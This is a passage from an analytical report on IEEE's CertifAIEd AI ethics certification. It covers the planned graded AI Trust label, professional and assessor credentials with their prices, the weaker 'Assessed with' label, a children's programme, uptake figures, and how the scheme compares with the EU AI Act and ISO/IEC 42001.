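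With CertifAIEd, the public sees the mark but not the scores behind it. IEEE SA said in its announcement that the joint specification is meant to lead to an "AI Trust" label with grades for six principles. A buyer could then see, for example, that a product does well on privacy but poorly on fairness.

The six principles are also broader than CertifAIEd's four sets. They include social and environmental well-being, as well as technical robustness and safety. Digicust and LG both mentioned technical robustness and safety when they described certificates that do not cover it. Human oversight, which CertifAIEd treats as part of accountability, becomes a separate principle. The six left out accountability, but it has since returned in P8000.1, the draft standard that grew out of the specification. IEEE SA's *IEEE 8000 Working Group* lists seven separate scores for that draft.

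But grades would not make assessors more independent. A lenient assessor can raise a grade as easily as grant a pass, and slight leniency may be harder to notice without a fixed pass mark. If LG AI Research had graded the ThinQ ON, readers would have had a more detailed result without more reason to trust it.

The new method may be more open than CertifAIEd because P8000.1 is going through IEEE's standards process, which the CertifAIEd criteria never did. Outsiders should eventually be able to read all the requirements behind a grade. IEEE SA also reported that MISSION KI, a German national AI initiative, had used the joint specification to develop its own quality and testing standards, which suggests people outside the partnership found it useful.

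Progress towards the label has been slow. The working group approved its first draft of P8000.1 on 22 April 2026, seventeen months after the announcement, and IEEE SA lists the standard as an active project authorised on 4 June 2026. The working group intends the standard to be the basis for a rating service and a certification programme, but no AI system appears to have received the AI Trust label yet.

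## 2025 and 2026: certifying people, a second label, and the extent of uptake

While the AI Trust label was still in preparation, IEEE SA reorganised CertifAIEd. The older scheme trained people only to assess AI systems. In 2025 and 2026 IEEE SA added a general qualification below the assessor level, open to people who may never assess a system, and a cheaper label for products that have been reviewed by an assessor but not certified.

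### A qualification for people who use AI

The CertifAIEd Professional Certification is for individuals. IEEE asks applicants for at least one year of experience using AI in their work. After IEEE has verified this, they take a course and an exam, and those who pass are certified for three years. The course covers ethics profiling, the four criteria sets and related regulation. IEEE expects applicants to include AI developers, legislators and people who work in human resources, insurance underwriting and legal departments.

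The entry requirement is low enough that somebody who has spent a year drafting reports with a chatbot might meet it. On another page for the same programme, IEEE lowers it further, to a year of AI experience "and/or" a year of project management, so a project manager who has never used AI could apparently apply.

That is reasonable for a course meant to spread basic knowledge. It fits less well with IEEE's statement that the certification demonstrates "experience and expertise in applying" its ethics method, because a candidate can pass without having applied the method to a real system. The certificate's wording, given in IEEE's *AI Ethics*, is more careful, stating that the holder has completed the programme's requirements and is a certified professional for three years.

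Certified professionals can also take short courses that each apply the four criteria sets to a particular industry, technology or body of law. IEEE awards a digital badge for each course.

### Lead and licensed assessors

Professionals who want to assess products go on to the Practical Assessment Master Class, which is built around a mock assessment and leads to the Lead Assessor credential. Participants practise describing how a system operates and whom it affects, identifying the values at stake, rating the ethical risks and choosing the criteria that apply. A lead assessor who then buys an annual licence becomes a licensed assessor and may award the "Assessed with" label.

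IEEE SA also teaches participants to create a Case for Ethics and to evaluate one. Assessors should know how to write one, but in the original method the applicant wrote it, and an assessor who wrote and evaluated a case for the same client would be judging their own work. IEEE SA's course description includes no rule against this.

IEEE refers people to a separate document for the transfer of older credentials, but some of the rules are on its web pages. Holders of an old assessor or lead assessor credential can enter the Master Class without taking the new professional course and exam. People who were lead assessors on 1 February 2026 could get their first year's licence free: six months automatically and six more if they completed the Master Class. IEEE says this discount ends on 1 September 2026, but IEEE SA gives existing assessors until June 2027 to complete the course and qualify for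 six free months, so an assessor would have to ask which date applies.

These are IEEE's list prices in US dollars:

| Item | Who pays | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certificate and exam | Individual | $499 for IEEE members, $649 for others |
| Self-study course | Individual | $699 for IEEE members, $799 for others |
| Repeat exam | Individual | $299 |
| Practical Assessment Master Class | Individual | $1,995 |
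| Assessor's licence | Lead assessor | $999 a year |
| Listing of an assessed product | Company | $499 a year |
| Upgrade from the label to full certification | Company | $2,999 once, less the listing fee |

The exam and the self-study course together cost $1,198 for members and $1,448 for non-members. IEEE's training partners set their own prices for live virtual courses. A newcomer who takes the self-study course, passes the exam on the first attempt and completes the first licensed year pays a total of $4,192 as a member or $4,442 as a non-member.

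Full product certification has no list price for companies that apply directly. IEEE SA says the cost and duration are "size and scope dependent".

### The "Assessed with" label

IEEE describes the assessment behind the label as "a basic review" and as a bridge between an unaudited product and a certified one. It says these assessments "do not meet the requirements" of product certification. Licensed lead assessors and organisations that IEEE calls Certification Assessment Collaborators may carry them out. The assessor then submits the result to a register of assessed products on the company's behalf.

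The label lacks two safeguards of the full certificate, a separate certifier and a pass mark. IEEE mentions no review of the assessor's work for the label, and it does not say that a product must reach any particular score to carry it. A certificate, by contrast, states that a product met the relevant criteria. Taken literally, "Assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd" means that a trained person examined the product using IEEE's method, whatever the result.

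Buyers could easily take the label to mean more than it does. "CertifAIEd" is a pun on "certified", so anyone who hears the label read aloud will hear an uncertified product called "certified". In its marketing, IEEE tells companies that the label "proves company dedication to ethical AI", and tells assessors that the logo will convey the trust people place in the IEEE brand. IEEE also calls the label "Assessed by" on some pages and "Assessed with" on others. Given what Wischnewski and colleagues found about trust in seals, a partly explained label from a well-known institution is likely to mislead people.

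Assessors may also have an incentive to be lenient. Licensed assessors pay $999 a year and presumably recover it from clients, who can choose a more lenient assessor next time. In full certification, a separate certifier can correct for this.

There is still a good case for a cheaper first step. Wiener Stadtwerke, the only applicant known to have described the work in detail, wrote 150 pages to certify a low-risk email sorter, and a small company may not have the staff for that. A basic review would show such a company where its product falls short before it commits to the full process. The prices also give companies a slight incentive to upgrade, since six years of listing fees cost almost as much as the upgrade. But IEEE sets no deadline for upgrading, so a company can keep the label for as long as it pays the listing fees.

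Whether the label does more good than harm probably depends on who sees it. A corporate buyer can request and read the assessment, but someone choosing a smart speaker in a shop sees only the logo, so the risk of confusion there seems to outweigh the benefit. IEEE could remove much of that risk by printing "not certified" on the logo and publishing the assessments.

### Responsible AI for Children

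In 2026 IEEE SA added a programme for products that children use or are likely to come across. IEEE SA publicised it on 14 October in a press release, *Responsible AI for Children* (2026), promising that certification would help ensure products were "ethically designed, independently tested and continually accountable".

The programme has a different basis from the rest of CertifAIEd. It draws on two published standards, IEEE 2089 on age-appropriate design and IEEE 7000, which IEEE does not list as a source for the general criteria. This makes the programme more open, because outsiders can read both standards.

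IEEE SA's flyer *Responsible AI for Children* divides the assessment into six parts. They cover the company's governance, the setting in which children will use the product, risk analysis, design, implementation and the product's retirement. Several items have no obvious equivalent in the four general sets, including age assurance (how a service establishes that a user is a child or an adult), features that put users in touch with one another, and whether the company involved the people affected. IEEE SA notes that UNICEF referred to IEEE 2089 and CertifAIEd in its December 2025 guidance on AI and children. This is a sign of recognition, but not an endorsement of any certificate.

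It is not clear that a company can obtain a certificate yet. IEEE SA's web page for the programme, *Responsible AI for Children*, describes it as a product certification programme but offers companies a foundation for "potential certification". IEEE SA names no product that has passed. LG's ThinQ ON would be an obvious candidate, since children can talk to it, but its 2025 certificate is based on the four general sets of criteria.

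### How many people and products

On 25 November 2026, IEEE's public register of certified professionals had 242 entries. Two people appeared twice, so the register listed 240 professionals, in 31 countries. The United States had 69, the United Kingdom 18 and South Korea 15. Austria, Canada, Germany and the United Arab Emirates had 12 each, Brazil had 11 and Australia 10. India had eight and China five, which is very few for countries with so many engineers.

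Only 19 of the 240 have a "Yes" in any of the register's three columns for higher levels (master skills, lead assessor and licensed assessor). So at most 19 people on the register held a licence to award the "Assessed with" label nearly ten months after the date IEEE chose for its introductory offer.

Some of these professionals came from the older assessor scheme. IEEE reported more than 300 authorised assessors under that scheme in December 2025, up from the 167 it had given Business Wire thirteen months earlier. Roughly 150 of the 240 certified professionals appear on a July 2026 copy of IEEE SA's assessor list, which has about 305 names. Together, the assessor list and the new register name just under 400 people. About half of the listed assessors are not on the new register. Some may not have transferred yet, and others may have let their credentials lapse.

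The lists are not well maintained. In late November 2026 the Master Class page still had an older list of about 185 assessors, so a company looking for an assessor would find different names depending on which page it opened.

The total number of certified products could not be established because IEEE SA's product registry still had no readable entries in mid-November 2026. Three certified systems have been publicly named. There may be others, since a company can keep its certificate private, but companies usually seek a mark in order to show it. Based on public information, the programme has about 80 certified professionals for every certified system.

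That ratio is understandable, since many professionals work in legal or personnel departments and took the course to do their own jobs better. But it means that CertifAIEd has so far grown mainly as a training programme, and that most lead assessors have probably never taken part in a full certification. The mock assessment in the Master Class may be the closest they have come to one.

### What "aligned with the EU AI Act" means

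The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI and puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or determines access to credit. None of the three named CertifAIEd systems is obviously high-risk, although TÜV SÜD described Digicust's software too vaguely for outsiders to be sure.

IEEE has varied its wording on how CertifAIEd relates to the law. In 2024 it called the programme "compatible with" upcoming regulations such as the Act. On its overview page, IEEE now tells companies that the product certificate "aligns with" emerging requirements, including the Act. IEEE's *From Compliance to Competitive Advantage* is the most cautious, describing CertifAIEd as "designed with the intent to align with the principles of" the Act.

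"Aligned" has no legal force here, unlike "presumption of conformity". If a high-risk system conforms to a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then checks each standard against the law. The presumption applies once the Official Journal of the EU publishes a reference to the standard. The CertifAIEd criteria have not been through this procedure, and IEEE itself says they are not an IEEE standard.

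A certified company must therefore prove its compliance with the Act in the same way as an uncertified one. The certificate also does not replace the CE marking that IEEE says high-risk systems need before deployment. The company's Case for Ethics may still save it some work, because records of human oversight, bias checks and assigned responsibilities are useful evidence under almost any AI law. The description "aligned" is fair if it means only that the subjects overlap.

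According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. But an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late. The rules for uses such as recruitment and credit now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028.

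EN 18286, on the quality management systems of AI providers, is the only harmonised standard in place so far. It took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The others are still in development. The delay gives voluntary schemes such as CertifAIEd an opening, because companies that want to prepare have little official material to work from. However, early applicants may have to redo part of the work once the official standards arrive.

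### ISO/IEC 42001 and the market

CertifAIEd's main competitor is probably ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 for how organisations manage AI. An auditor checks whether the organisation has identified its risks, set controls and arranged human oversight. The certificate covers the management system, so a certified company could still release a biased product. CertifAIEd's biggest advantage over ISO/IEC 42001 is that it examines one system at a time, although many of its criteria also concern the organisation.

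There are no comparable totals of certificates for the two schemes, but the number of bodies that can issue them gives some idea of uptake. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* that the accreditation authority for Australia and New Zealand alone had approved four certification bodies for ISO/IEC 42001 by September 2026. IEEE SA and TÜV SÜD are the only organisations publicly known to have issued a CertifAIEd product certificate anywhere.

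Accreditation also affects the quality of certification. An accreditation authority checks that a certifier is competent and impartial, and it does not own the standard. In CertifAIEd, IEEE SA owns the criteria, authorises the assessors and certifiers, and collects fees from assessors and companies. Accreditation does not guarantee a good audit, but it gives buyers a body outside the scheme to complain to. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor CertifAIEd certification gives a presumption of conformity under the EU AI Act.

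In *From Compliance to Competitive Advantage*, IEEE claims that its mark brings faster sales, easier access to regulated markets and lower premiums for AI insurance, but it names no insurer that offers a discount or customer that signed sooner. Its one case study, Vienna, is a poor example because Wien Energie uses the email sorter internally and did not have to sell it.

A legal requirement would create demand regardless of the evidence on sales, but no regulator or public buyer appears to require CertifAIEd. The closest thing to official backing is in Dubai, where the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government has run IEEE SA's assessor training. Officials trained there may well later ask suppliers for the mark, but there is no sign that any have done so yet.
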